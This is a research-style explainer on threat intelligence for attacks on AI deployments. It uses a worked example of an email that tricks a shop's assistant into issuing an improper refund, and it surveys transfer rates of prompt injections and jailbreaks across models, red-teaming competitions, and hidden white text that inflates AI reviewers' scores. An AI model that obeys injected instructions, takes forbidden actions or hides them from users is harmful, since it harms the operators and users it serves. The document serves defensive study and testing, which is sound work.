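# Deployment-specific and transferable threat intelligence for AI systems

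## Two kinds of finding about attacks on AI systems

Threat intelligence is attack information that analysts have checked, combined and explained to help defenders decide what to do. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reserves the term for threat information that somebody has analysed or enriched "to provide the necessary context for decision-making processes". For an AI system, it covers how people have attacked the system or could attack it. Defenders use it to test for those attacks before release and to watch for them afterwards.

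Some findings about attacks on AI systems apply to only one system, because the attack depends on that system's particular combination of model, instructions and tools. Others apply to many systems, and security teams turn them into general detection rules. A team that mistakes a local finding for a general one spends effort on attacks that cannot hurt it. If it dismisses a general finding as irrelevant to its own system, it stays vulnerable to an attack that others have already seen.

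The phrase "AI threat intelligence" often refers to intelligence about criminals who use AI, rather than about attacks on AI systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes such criminals automating malware, writing targeted phishing messages and faking voices and video before it discusses attacks on AI itself. OWASP, an open community for software security, has an initiative called *AI Threat Intelligence and Response* that studies how large language models (LLMs) can write exploits for newly published vulnerabilities. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), part of the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, announced that it would collect both threats to AI-enabled systems and malicious uses of AI in one knowledge base.

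Attacks on AI systems and attacks that misuse them have different targets. If a criminal has a chatbot write phishing emails, the victims are the people who receive them, and the campaign belongs to ordinary threat intelligence. If the criminal first needed a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, that jailbreak is an attack on an AI system. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in its review of threats, which covers attacks on LLM systems but not the consequences of misuse.

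### What a deployment consists of

A deployment is one AI system as it runs, consisting of the model version, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the tools, the data sources, the filters and the permissions. Moia and colleagues similarly define an LLM system as a set of software components that surround a model and vary with the system's purpose, and they conclude that a security assessment must cover the weaknesses of every component. Two companies using the same model can have deployments that fail in different ways.

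Suppose three companies each use an AI assistant. Shop A's assistant reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. Travel agency B runs the same model and also answers customers' emails, but its tools search for flights and change bookings, and it cannot pay out money. Shop C has the same tools as A but a different model. A receives an email containing text addressed to the assistant, and the assistant issues a refund that the sender is not entitled to.

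*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of such an application into eight stages, which show where the email got in. A user or an employee enters a request. The client, the software that coordinates the process, looks up the available tools and sends the model the request and the list of tools. The model may draw on stored documents or memory, and answers with a plan of tool calls. The client runs the tools, collects the results, and builds a new prompt from them. The model uses this prompt to produce its final response, which the client delivers. Several stages can repeat before the last one.

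At shop A, the customer's email arrives as a tool result, which the client places in the prompt beside the operator's instructions. The model cannot reliably treat the email as material to read and the instructions as orders to follow. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in what a model reads so that it acts against its operator or user. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in outside content, such as this email. Zhang and colleagues list user input, retrieved documents and the output of outside services as other entry points, and one of their examples is an email search that returns a message containing a command.

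A jailbreak usually comes from the user, at the first stage. Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) follows OWASP in counting it as one, whereas Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected in January 2024 that NIST had misclassified jailbreaks this way. Separating the two helps in judging where else an attack might work. A jailbreak has to overcome what the developer trained into the model. The email at A also has to get past the model, but it achieves nothing without a refund tool.

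### Findings, signatures and the sets they apply to

A finding is a record of an attack or attempted attack and the conditions under which somebody saw it. For shop A, the record consists of the email, its result, and the model version, system prompt and refund tool permissions on that day.

One improper refund proves that the attack is possible but gives little idea of how often it works, since a language model can respond differently to the same input. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve their stated goal. If A's engineers send the email 20 times to a test copy of the system and the copy issues 7 refunds, the rate is 35%. The rate could be much higher if the stated goal were only to make the assistant promise a refund.

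A signature flags inputs or behaviour that resemble a known attack. It may be a rule written in a format such as NOVA, which is designed for prompts, or a classifier trained on examples. Its false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. If A receives 10,000 legitimate emails and one attack a day, a signature with a 1% false positive rate raises about 100 false alarms a day and at most one true alarm. A business that receives 200 emails a day would get about two false alarms a day from the same signature, which it might tolerate.

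A finding about an attack on an AI system is deployment-specific if the analyst claims it for only one deployment. It is transferable if the analyst claims it for other specified deployments too. Calling a finding "transferable" is therefore incomplete without saying which other deployments it applies to.

One analyst might claim that the email at A works on every deployment of this model version that reads outside email and can issue refunds. Another might claim that it works on every deployment that issues refunds based on an email without human approval, whatever the model. Both call the finding transferable. They disagree about shop C, which has the same tools but a different model, and a test on C would show that at least one of them is wrong.

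Calling a finding "deployment-specific" also requires evidence, because it claims that the attack fails elsewhere. Testing the attack only on deployment A does not support that claim. If A's model version or system prompt changes, A counts as a different deployment, and the finding needs to be checked again even there.

### Attack transfer and signature transfer

Attack transfer means an attack that succeeds on one deployment also succeeds on another. Signature transfer means a signature built from attacks on one deployment detects attacks on another at an acceptable false positive rate. Either can happen without the other, as the example of the three companies shows.

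| | A's signature also works there | A's signature does not work there |
|---|---|---|
| **The attack also succeeds there** | The email gets an improper refund out of C. A's rule against text that addresses the assistant flags it, and C's ordinary mail seldom sets the rule off. | The email gets an improper refund out of C. A's signature looks for a turn of phrase that A's model uses just before such a refund, and C's model words its replies differently. |
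| **The attack fails there** | The email reaches B, which has no refund tool. A's rule against text that addresses the assistant flags it all the same. | The email reaches B and fails. A's signature checks refund calls against orders, and B makes no refund calls for it to check. |

The lower left cell is the easiest to misread. B's alarm is a true positive, because the email is not legitimate input, but it has not saved B any money. B does learn that somebody is sending such emails, and the sender's next attempt may target the booking tools. But if B reports its alarms as stopped attacks, it overstates what the signature has done. The error in the upper right cell is more dangerous, because C would see no alarms and might conclude that nobody had attacked it.

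Gill and colleagues at Microsoft built a system for companies that run several AI services with separate model stacks, where the services aren't allowed to share users' prompts with each other. When one service flags a suspicious prompt, the software removes personal details, converts the remaining text into a string of bits that roughly preserves its meaning, and flips some bits at random to protect privacy. The other services compare this fingerprint with their own traffic. The system reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrong matches, where 1 is best) of 0.94, against 0.77 for SimHash, an older fingerprinting method. In a test at the scale of a large company, it linked related prompts with 79.2% accuracy. These figures are relevant to signature transfer because they measure how well the system matches similar prompts, but they don't measure whether a matched prompt would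 have succeeded against the second service.

### Precision against reach

The most local form of the finding at shop A consists of the specific email, model version, system prompt and refund tool involved. A's engineers can act on it within the hour, for instance by holding back any email with the same wording, and hardly any honest customers will notice. But the finding is narrow and becomes outdated as soon as the attacker rewrites the email or A changes its assistant.

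Making a finding more abstract widens its reach but makes it less precise. A more abstract version of this finding would describe outside text that tells an assistant to pay money. This version covers C and many other businesses, and it still applies if the attacker changes the wording. But it also covers a customer's legitimate request for a refund, which the refund address exists to receive.

Ordinary computer security has long worked with the same trade-off. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) explain it in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* using the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks the traces of an attack by how hard they are for the attacker to change. Hashes, short codes computed from the exact content of a file, are at the bottom. They are precise but fragile, since a trivial change to the file produces a new hash. Tactics, techniques and procedures,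 the attacker's whole way of working, are at the top. They are hard to change but much less precise for detecting attacks. Entries generally become fewer towards the top. In January 2023, AlienVault, an open exchange for threat intelligence, held about 5.5 million hashes of one common type, some 27,000 malware families and 631 groups of attackers. Domain names, in the middle of the pyramid, were an exception at almost 65 million, and Paine and colleagues want further research into why.

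The pyramid only partly fits AI deployments because it deals with changes on the attacker's side. A finding about an AI system can also go out of date through changes on the defender's side, and a finding that survives one kind of change may not survive the other. For example, a rule that matches the exact text of the email would work at A, B and C until the attacker reworded it. A rule that examines A's refund calls would still work after any rewording, but it would be no use to B.

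*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a way to reduce the trade-off, designed for computers and network traffic. Defenders first look for observations that occur however the attacker carries out the technique, then pick those most specific to malicious behaviour, and finally add exceptions for harmless cases, using values that the attacker cannot easily alter. At shop A, every version of the attack includes the refund call, but so does every honest refund. A would therefore need an exception for refunds that match a returned parcel in the warehouse records, which no customer can edit by email. With that exception the rule is precise again, but it now depends on A's warehouse records. C could use the same idea and would have to write its own exception.

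### From indicators of compromise to CTI4AI

Security teams have traditionally exchanged indicators of compromise, which Paine and colleagues define as observable artefacts relating to an attacker or their activities, such as a file hash or the address of a server that controls infected machines. Teams describe threats in common formats such as STIX and send the descriptions over the TAXII protocol. The aim, in a phrase Johnson and colleagues take from the security specialist Tony Sager, is for "one organization's detection" to "become another's prevention". Johnson and colleagues also require the receiving organisation to confirm that the information is correct and the threat is relevant before it acts. With ordinary software, an organisation can often judge relevance by looking up which version it runs, but the email at shop A has no version number to look up.

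MITRE modelled ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques against AI, on its older catalogue for ordinary computer systems. In *CTI4AI*, Nguyen, Morgan and Mittal (2022) treat ATLAS as an early effort and present a prototype that produces shareable records from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. They used the fast gradient method, which calculates which way to change each pixel to increase the model's error, then shifts it slightly in that direction. With the strength of the change set at 0.2, accuracy fell from 90.74% to 44.41%.

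An encoder then turns the result into a record in an adapted form of STIX, with new fields for details such as the type of attack, the users affected and how the model is hosted. Nguyen and colleagues propose distributing the records through a TAXII server. They call the whole system a work in progress.

The sample record shows how easy it is to leave out the set S. According to its description, the attack is possible against an object recognition model with this architecture and training data. The test covered one trained copy, and a reader cannot tell whether the claim extends to every ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The record also rates the attack as "easy", although the fast gradient method requires access to the model's internals. The rating is therefore a poor guide to how hard the attack would be for an outsider who can only send pictures to the system and see its answers.

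CTI4AI dealt with a model on its own. Half a year later, *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrated indirect prompt injection against applications built around language models, where the surrounding tools and data determine what an attack can do. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024) then opened a STIX-based exchange where trusted contributors can share anonymised incidents from AI systems in operation.

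Public sources still contain little about deployments. AVID, an open database of AI vulnerabilities, focuses on model development and does not currently cover the operation of models. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on its website. The AI Incident Database is far larger, with 1,366 incidents by March 2026. Its entries reliably identify the organisation and system involved, but contributors fill in the more detailed classifications inconsistently.

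*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that no single LLM deployment sees enough attack traffic to characterise new patterns quickly, which would explain the demand for transferable findings. Even in ordinary security, there is little research on how to produce such findings. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a survey of how AI can help produce threat intelligence, counted 44 papers on collecting attack data and 71 on using intelligence from others. Only 16 dealt with the step in between, where an analyst turns one organisation's data into something another can use.

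## How often an attack on one system works on another

The transfer rate from system s to system t is the share of attacks succeeding on s that also succeed on t. It usually differs between the two directions. Suppose testers try the same attacks on a weak system and a strong one, and 80 attacks break the weak system, 20 break the strong one, and 18 break both. The transfer rate is 18 out of 20, or 90%, from the strong system to the weak one, but only 18 out of 80, or 22.5%, from the weak system to the strong one.

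Both rates count the same 18 attacks but divide them by different numbers. If S and T are the sets of attacks that succeed on s and t, then:

- transfer rate from s to t = |S ∩ T| / |S|
- transfer rate from t to s = |S ∩ T| / |T|

The strong-to-weak rate is four times the weak-to-strong rate because 80 attacks work on the weak system and only 20 work on the strong one. Even if all 20 also worked on the weak system, the weak-to-strong rate would be only 25%. A low rate in that direction can simply mean that the target is strong.

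The transfer rate is more informative when compared with the share of all attacks that succeed on the target. Suppose the testers tried 200 attacks. On the strong system, 10% of all attacks succeeded, compared with 22.5% of those that broke the weak one. On the weak system, 40% of all attacks succeeded, compared with 90% of those that broke the strong one. The ratio is 2.25 in both directions. A ratio of 1 would mean that success on one system does not help predict success on the other.

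### The same 630 attacks on six models

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested the same set of attacks on six models. They gave each model the same browser-operating software and 18 everyday tasks on copies of six websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn, and planted messages in parts of the pages that outsiders can edit. Each message combined one of seven principles of human persuasion with one of five ways of manipulating language models, which made 35 messages and, across the 18 tasks, 630 attacks per model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the planted button or link.

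| Model | Successful attacks out of 630 | Ordinary tasks completed | Average transfer rate to the other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 89% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 22% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 83% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 61% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 61% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 67% | 39.1% |

The transfer rate falls steadily as the number of successful attacks on a model rises. Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks on more robust models transfer better. Llama 4 Maverick has the second-highest transfer rate, but it may look more robust than it is. It completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed because the agent never got far enough to click anything.

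GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are at the two extremes. Of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, 71 (88.8%) also worked on DeepSeek-R1. Those 71 were 26.0% of the 273 attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a share that could not have exceeded 29.3% because only 80 attacks worked on GPT-5. In either direction, an attack that had worked on one model was about twice as likely as an average attack to work on the other. So GPT-5's owner should not dismiss an attack found on DeepSeek-R1, even though most such attacks will fail on GPT-5.

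Nobody adjusted these 630 attacks to any particular model. Real attackers adjust theirs, and an attack refined against one model may transfer differently.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has run competitions in which people write new attacks against specific agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, in 44 simulated applications such as a medical clerk with access to patient records. In each application, the attacker had to make the agent carry out a specific forbidden act, called a behaviour. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks through outside content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat.

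The organisers tried attacks written for one model on the others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on less robust ones, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The organisers also ran 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. Most of the agents broke their rules on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts.

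*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition limited to indirect prompt injection. It had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved tools, 15 coding and 8 operating a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. About 272,000 attempts produced 8,648 successes, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

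Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and reran them on the 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models at rates between 44% and 81%. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% worked on more vulnerable models.

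Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that get past strong safety training must exploit a more fundamental weakness, which other models share. The scenarios could also explain part of the difference. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If any model is easy to fool in those 13, the attacks would transfer well whatever their wording. Participants could also reuse a successful idea on other models, which would make later attacks more alike and raise the transfer rates.

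Chance also affects the results, because each attack got one run per model, and many failed when rerun on the model they had originally beaten. Even for the Claude and GPT models, the organisers say only that 50% or more of these reruns succeeded. A transfer rate of 44% might therefore be close to the rate at which the same attacks succeed again on their original model. To measure how much less often an attack works on a new system, a team also needs to rerun it on the old one.

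### How the choice of attacks biases the figures

The rerun used only attacks that had already succeeded at least once, which is why 45% of them worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5% of attempts during the competition. The 45% figure is useful for estimating how often an attack that has already worked elsewhere will succeed, but it is far too high an estimate for attempts in ordinary traffic.

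The set also contains more attacks that worked on weak models, because people had broken those models more often. It includes 344 attacks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 that worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The five Claude and GPT models together account for 609 attacks, or 23%. An average over the whole set therefore mainly reflects how attacks on weaker models transfer, and will understate the danger to a strong model from attacks that have beaten other strong models.

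Claude Opus 4.5's total illustrates the problem. About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the set, worked on it, but the set included 44 attacks originally found on Opus 4.5 itself, and at least half of those worked again. At most about 1.7% of the attacks found on other models worked on it, yet attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more than 10% of the time. Publishing a separate rate for each source model, as Dziemian and colleagues do in their full matrix, avoids most of this distortion.

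The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally run around their models. The tested models therefore lacked that protection, and results may be quite different for a deployment with its own filters.

### Attacks that work widely with small changes

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that most attacks in the 2025 competition were closely tailored to one pair of behaviour and model, but a significant minority worked on several behaviours and models with minimal changes. "Tailored" describes how people wrote the attacks and does not mean that each one was tried elsewhere and failed.

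To find the widely effective attacks, the organisers converted each successful single-message attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They linked each attack to any of its 100 nearest neighbours that had a different target behaviour and a similarity above 0.9. Attacks connected by a chain of links formed a cluster. One template they found succeeded on 58% of behaviours on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, with only the harmful request changed.

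Dziemian and colleagues used the same embedding model but linked attacks at a similarity above 0.8. They found five clusters that covered at least three scenarios. The largest contained 63 near-identical submissions that presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel. These worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours and across 9 models. The scenarios differ in their tools, instructions and goals, so this cluster is also evidence that a template can work in different applications.

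But the cluster's 63 successes cover at most a third of the 189 possible pairs of 21 behaviours and 9 models, and one participant wrote all of them. The clusters also leave out failures, so they can't be used to calculate the template's success rate. Across the competition, attempts that framed the task as a simulation, game or fiction succeeded 3.7% of the time, only slightly above the 3.2% for all attempts.

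Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen but did not transfer to any closed model. A claim that an attack is deployment-specific needs evidence that it fails on other systems, and these records provide it. However, each attack was run only once per model, so some of the 95 might succeed on a closed model if tried again.

### Instructions hidden in papers sent to AI reviewers

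Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, tested attacks refined against a particular model. They hid white text in 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, and asked AI reviewers to rate the papers from 1 to 10. A second model rewrote the hidden text for up to three rounds, using the reviewer's response each time. They then tried the text that worked best on each reviewer model on the others.

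| Reviewer | Average rating without an attack | With text refined on Gemini 2.5 Pro | With text refined on DeepSeek-Chat | With text refined on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 10.00 | 8.82 | 9.12 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 9.84 | 10.00 | 9.78 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.77 | 5.88 | 7.96 |

Transfer again depended on the direction. Text refined on GPT-5 raised DeepSeek-Chat's average rating by 2.72 points, while text refined on DeepSeek-Chat raised GPT-5's by only 0.15. DeepSeek-Chat already gave very high ratings in response to the initial text, so the attacker had little reason to strengthen it, and refinement usually stopped after about one round. These averages can't be converted into the share of attacks that transferred, and the scale's maximum of 10 limits how much an attack on DeepSeek-Chat can gain.

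The attack's success also depends on how the application reads a paper. Zhou and colleagues used software that extracts the text from the PDF, including text too faint for a person to see. They point out that an application that turns the pages into images would not pass the hidden text to the model. Two conferences could therefore use the same model and only one of them be vulnerable to this attack.

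### Newer measurements

TRAP and the AI-reviewer study used models from 2025 or earlier, and the 2026 competition also used models from 2025. Later papers have added measurements, often on the same generation of models, and the results depend heavily on the type of attack.

Strings of characters produced by automated search transfer poorly between model families. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) covers suffixes built with GCG, an algorithm that uses a model's internal calculations to find text that makes it comply. On Qwen3-4B, the model used to build them, suffixes built for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time, and those built to work across tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time. On the larger Qwen3-32B, the rates were 24.7% and 36.0%. On GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both rates were below 2%.

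Jailbreaks written in ordinary language can transfer much more often. In *ICON* (2026), conversations that had jailbroken Claude 4.5 worked on GPT-4o 95.9% of the time and on Llama-4 92.3% of the time. The GPT-4o rate may be high partly because it is an older model. Rates were lower in *JailBound* (2026), where attacks prepared on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.9% on a Gemma model. The attacks in these papers differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of wording, but transfer rates clearly vary too much for "jailbreaks transfer" to be a useful claim.

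Among open models, *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) again found strong asymmetry. The largest model was much less vulnerable to conversation templates discovered on other models.

The evidence for newer models is more scattered. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) compared coding agents running GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on poisoned software repositories. Requests to run tests led to the highest attack success in every configuration, but the absolute rates varied substantially. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) showed that an automated attacker trained on one model can be effective against others, including GPT-6-Luna, although such an attacker writes new text for each attack. No study yet seems to have taken attacks from each of several 2026 models and tried them on all the others.

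A low transfer rate does not prove that the target is secure. *Heads of Security* (2026) makes this point about its own figures, which come from attackers trained against GPT-OSS-20B and then tried on other models. An attacker trained directly against one of those models might do much better.

### Why attacks transfer

Researchers first studied this question with image classifiers. In the 2010s, they found that a picture altered to fool one classifier often fooled another that had been trained separately. An attacker could therefore prepare the picture on their own model without access to the target's internals. Researchers have since tested two explanations for this transfer fairly directly in language models.

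One explanation for transfer is that similar models share weaknesses. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses to each of the 10,329 resulting inputs from each of 20 open models. They measured a jailbreak's strength by the average harmfulness of its ten responses, and counted it as a success on the target model if the most harmful response scored above 0.5 out of 1.

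The similarity of two models was measured with 10,000 harmless prompts, so the measure doesn't depend on how the models respond to dangerous requests. Each prompt was paired with the 100 others that a model represented most similarly inside its network, which gave a set of pairs for each model. The similarity score was the number of pairs the two models had in common, divided by the number of pairs that appeared in either set.

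Across all 190 pairs of models, the more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. They mixed in some of the imitating model's own refusals so that it would not forget its safety training. Jailbreaks developed on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. The result applies to jailbreaks on models with no tools or filters around them.

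The other explanation concerns chat templates, the markers that separate system, user and assistant text in a model's input. *ChatInject* (2025) wrapped injected messages in one model's template and placed them in another model's input. The more similar the template was to the target model's own, the more often the attack succeeded. GPT-OSS resisted foreign templates comparatively well but showed the same tendency.

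Other explanations are plausible interpretations of results rather than findings from an experiment designed to test them:

- Dziemian and colleagues attribute their widely effective templates to weaknesses in how models learn to follow instructions. They also suspect that attacks imitating a model's reasoning transfer slightly less well because models expect different reasoning formats.
- *ICON* attributes its high rates to a tendency, shared across models, to defer to authoritative contexts.
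- Zhou and colleagues think GPT-5 resisted text refined on DeepSeek-Chat because its training targeted blunt commands. They compared several kinds of text, but did not vary the training.

### When the model stays the same

Most of these studies, including the competition reruns, TRAP, the reviewer study and the jailbreak papers, change the model and keep the application fixed. In the earlier example of three companies, they are relevant to shop C, which has shop A's tools but a different model. There is much less evidence about cases like travel agency B, which has A's model but different tools, and almost all of it comes from coding agents.

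*CARI* (2026) gives the clearest figures. It developed attacks on mini-swe-agent, a minimal coding agent, then ran them with the same models inside commercial products. With GPT-5.4-mini, the success rate fell from 84.7% on mini-swe-agent to 61.3% in OpenAI's Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 98.0% to 58.7% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

These averages combine attack goals with very different success rates. Collecting the machine's network address worked every time in all configurations, while changing file permissions never worked in either product. The attacks whose success rates fell most also contained openly security-related commands, so these results alone cannot establish whether the products resist the harmful action or only the words that describe it. If they resist only the words, a reworded attack might still transfer.

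Two further studies compared coding agents that used the same model. In *EVOMAL* (2026), an attack that plants malicious skills, which are reusable instructions for an agent, also worked on two other coding agents. The researchers gave each agent the same model, the same malicious skills and the same search results. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports that vulnerability varied substantially between agents built on Qwen3-Coder-30B.

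*Trojan Horse* (2026) varied both the model and the software around it. Changing the model inside a fixed coding agent moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, and the paper concludes that the model matters more than the software. *CARI*'s drop of 39 points in Claude Code shows that the software can matter just as much. The results may differ because *CARI* moved from a bare agent to finished products, while *Trojan Horse* included several finished products among its agents. In *Trojan Horse*, attacks that destroy data transferred at a rate of 63%, compared with 36% for attacks that insert a backdoor, because backdoors depend more on how each agent reads and edits code.

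A model's settings can also affect how well attacks transfer to it. In *Heads of Security*, asking for more reasoning lowered transfer to some models but made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite more vulnerable to all three attackers. A finding should therefore include the reasoning setting along with the model version.

### What ties an attack to one deployment

An attack's dependence on the user's request is one of the better-tested limits on transfer. *SkillJect* (2026) placed attacks in skills and then gave the agent different tasks with the same skill. The attacks' success rate dropped to between 70% and 80%, depending on the category. Korgul and colleagues instead tailored attacks to the user's task, rewriting up to 20% of an attack's text to mention it. Successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 for one calendar task, and from 14 to 35 for one food-delivery task. They chose the two most vulnerable tasks,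 so the gain on others could be smaller.

Where the text appears can matter even more. On TRAP's copy of LinkedIn, attacks in a profile's "About" section succeeded more than half the time on three open models, while attacks in a random post succeeded at most 4% of the time. A deployment that never reads profiles would avoid most of this danger without changing its model.

It is less clear how much an attack depends on the target's tool names. In the 2026 competition, attackers knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. The transfer test kept each attack in its original scenario, so the names always matched, and the test didn't measure what happens when another company names its tools differently. In the competition described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), 839 participants attacked an email assistant without knowing the names of the email tool or its arguments,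 and the organisers added a random ending to the tool's name to prevent guessing. About 29,000 different prompts still triggered the tool correctly, so knowing the name is evidently not essential, though it may help.

Filters made a larger difference. Only about 3,000 of those prompts also got past the defences, which included a commercial classifier and a language model acting as a judge. Recording only whether the model complied would have overstated complete successes almost tenfold. The organisers had told participants which defences they faced, so attackers without that information would probably have done worse.

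Quirks in how an application assembles its prompt may also affect whether an attack transfers. *QueryIPI* (2025) changed the models inside several coding agents and found an average attack success rate of 26%, with a peak of 95% for GPT-5 in an agent called Cline. The researchers attribute weaker results in GitHub Copilot to the way it joins all tool descriptions into one unstructured line, which they think tied the attack to the original model. This explanation still needs to be tested with an experiment that changes only the layout.

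Experiments that change only the operator's system prompt are also hard to find. In the closest one, Abdelnabi and colleagues moved attacks from the email assistant to a simplified coding agent with a new system prompt, context and tools. The attacks succeeded 37% of the time. On file-management tasks the rate was 28% to 45%, apparently with paraphrased attacks. Travel agency B could take this as a warning that attacks written for other applications may still affect it, but the 37% figure doesn't estimate its own risk because its assistant has different tools and filters. Nobody has published a comparison of two companies' live assistants running the same model.

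## Recording a finding and confirming it on the system where it was found

To confirm a finding, a team has to show that the attack works on the deployment where it was first seen, measure how often it works there, and identify which parts of it are necessary. The team does this before testing the attack on other systems, because those results have to be compared with the original success rate.

Suppose a second malicious email reaches shop A. It contains an order number in A's usual format and the name of the refund tool, and the assistant issues a refund the sender is not entitled to. A's engineers have the email and a payment record, but limited time to investigate before some part of the assistant changes.

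### Saving the configuration and the logs

The engineers first save everything that determined what the model read and what it could do:

- the exact model version, with its reasoning setting and its temperature, which controls how much its answers vary
- the system prompt
- the tools' names, descriptions and permissions
- the stored documents and memory available to the model
- the filters and their thresholds
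- the version of the client software that assembles the prompt
- the full log of messages, tool calls and tool results, in order

Client software is easy to forget, but it can change the model's input without causing an error. Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, describes a case in a competition for coding agents. Nguyen's local copy of the scoring system gave the model a name that made the client software label tool results differently. The runs finished normally and the scores looked alike, with 3 and 5 of 24 tasks solved locally and 4 and 4 on the hosted version. The difference became clear only when Nguyen rebuilt the prompts and counted their tokens, the units of text a model processes. The counts matched the server's in 106 of 114 calls with the unexpected label and in none with the intended one.

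These labels could matter more for prompt injection than for coding, because they mark whether the text the model reads comes from a user or a tool. Shop A should therefore compare the actual requests that the live system and the test copy send to the model.

Nguyen's test software starts a run only if eight recorded hashes, including those of the code, settings and model files, still match. A's engineers can do the same for the parts they control. If another company hosts the model, the engineers have no model files to hash, but they can record the exact version name and the date, and avoid general names that the provider may later point to a newer model.

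### Splitting the attack into parts

The engineers then divide the attack into five parts, so that they can change each part separately.

| Part | Question | Second email to shop A |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | How did the text reach the model? | In a customer's email, which arrived as a tool result |
| Technique | How does the text influence the model? | It presents itself as an instruction to the assistant |
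| Local details | What does it contain that belongs to this deployment? | The order-number format and the refund tool's name |
| Goal | What did the attacker want? | A refund that the sender is not entitled to |
| Effect | What did the deployment do? | It made one refund call, and the payment went through |

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the security of AI agents, separates the entry point from the harm for a similar reason. Its five kinds of entry and seven kinds of harm give 35 combinations. One entry point can lead to several harms, and an attacker can often reach the same harm through several entry points. If A's record lists only "email injection", the engineers may secure the inbox and overlook that an attacker could trigger the same refund through the chat window.

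Memory can be either an effect or an entry point. If an email plants a false refund rule in the assistant's memory, the altered memory is the effect. If the assistant issues a refund a week later because of that rule, memory is the entry point. Two linked records, one for the altered memory and one for the refund, describe this more clearly than a single record.

The attacker's goal and the attack's effect also need separate entries. The assistant might promise a refund without issuing it, or try to issue one and hit a spending limit. Both fall short of the goal, but they need different fixes.

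### Replaying the attack in a safe copy

The safe copy has the saved configuration, invented customers, a dummy payment service and no connection to live systems. Its refund tool should accept the same calls as the real one and return realistic responses, since the model may behave differently after an error message. AgentCanary, by Li and colleagues, takes this approach by giving agents working tools to use on inboxes, web pages and virtual bank accounts created for each test.

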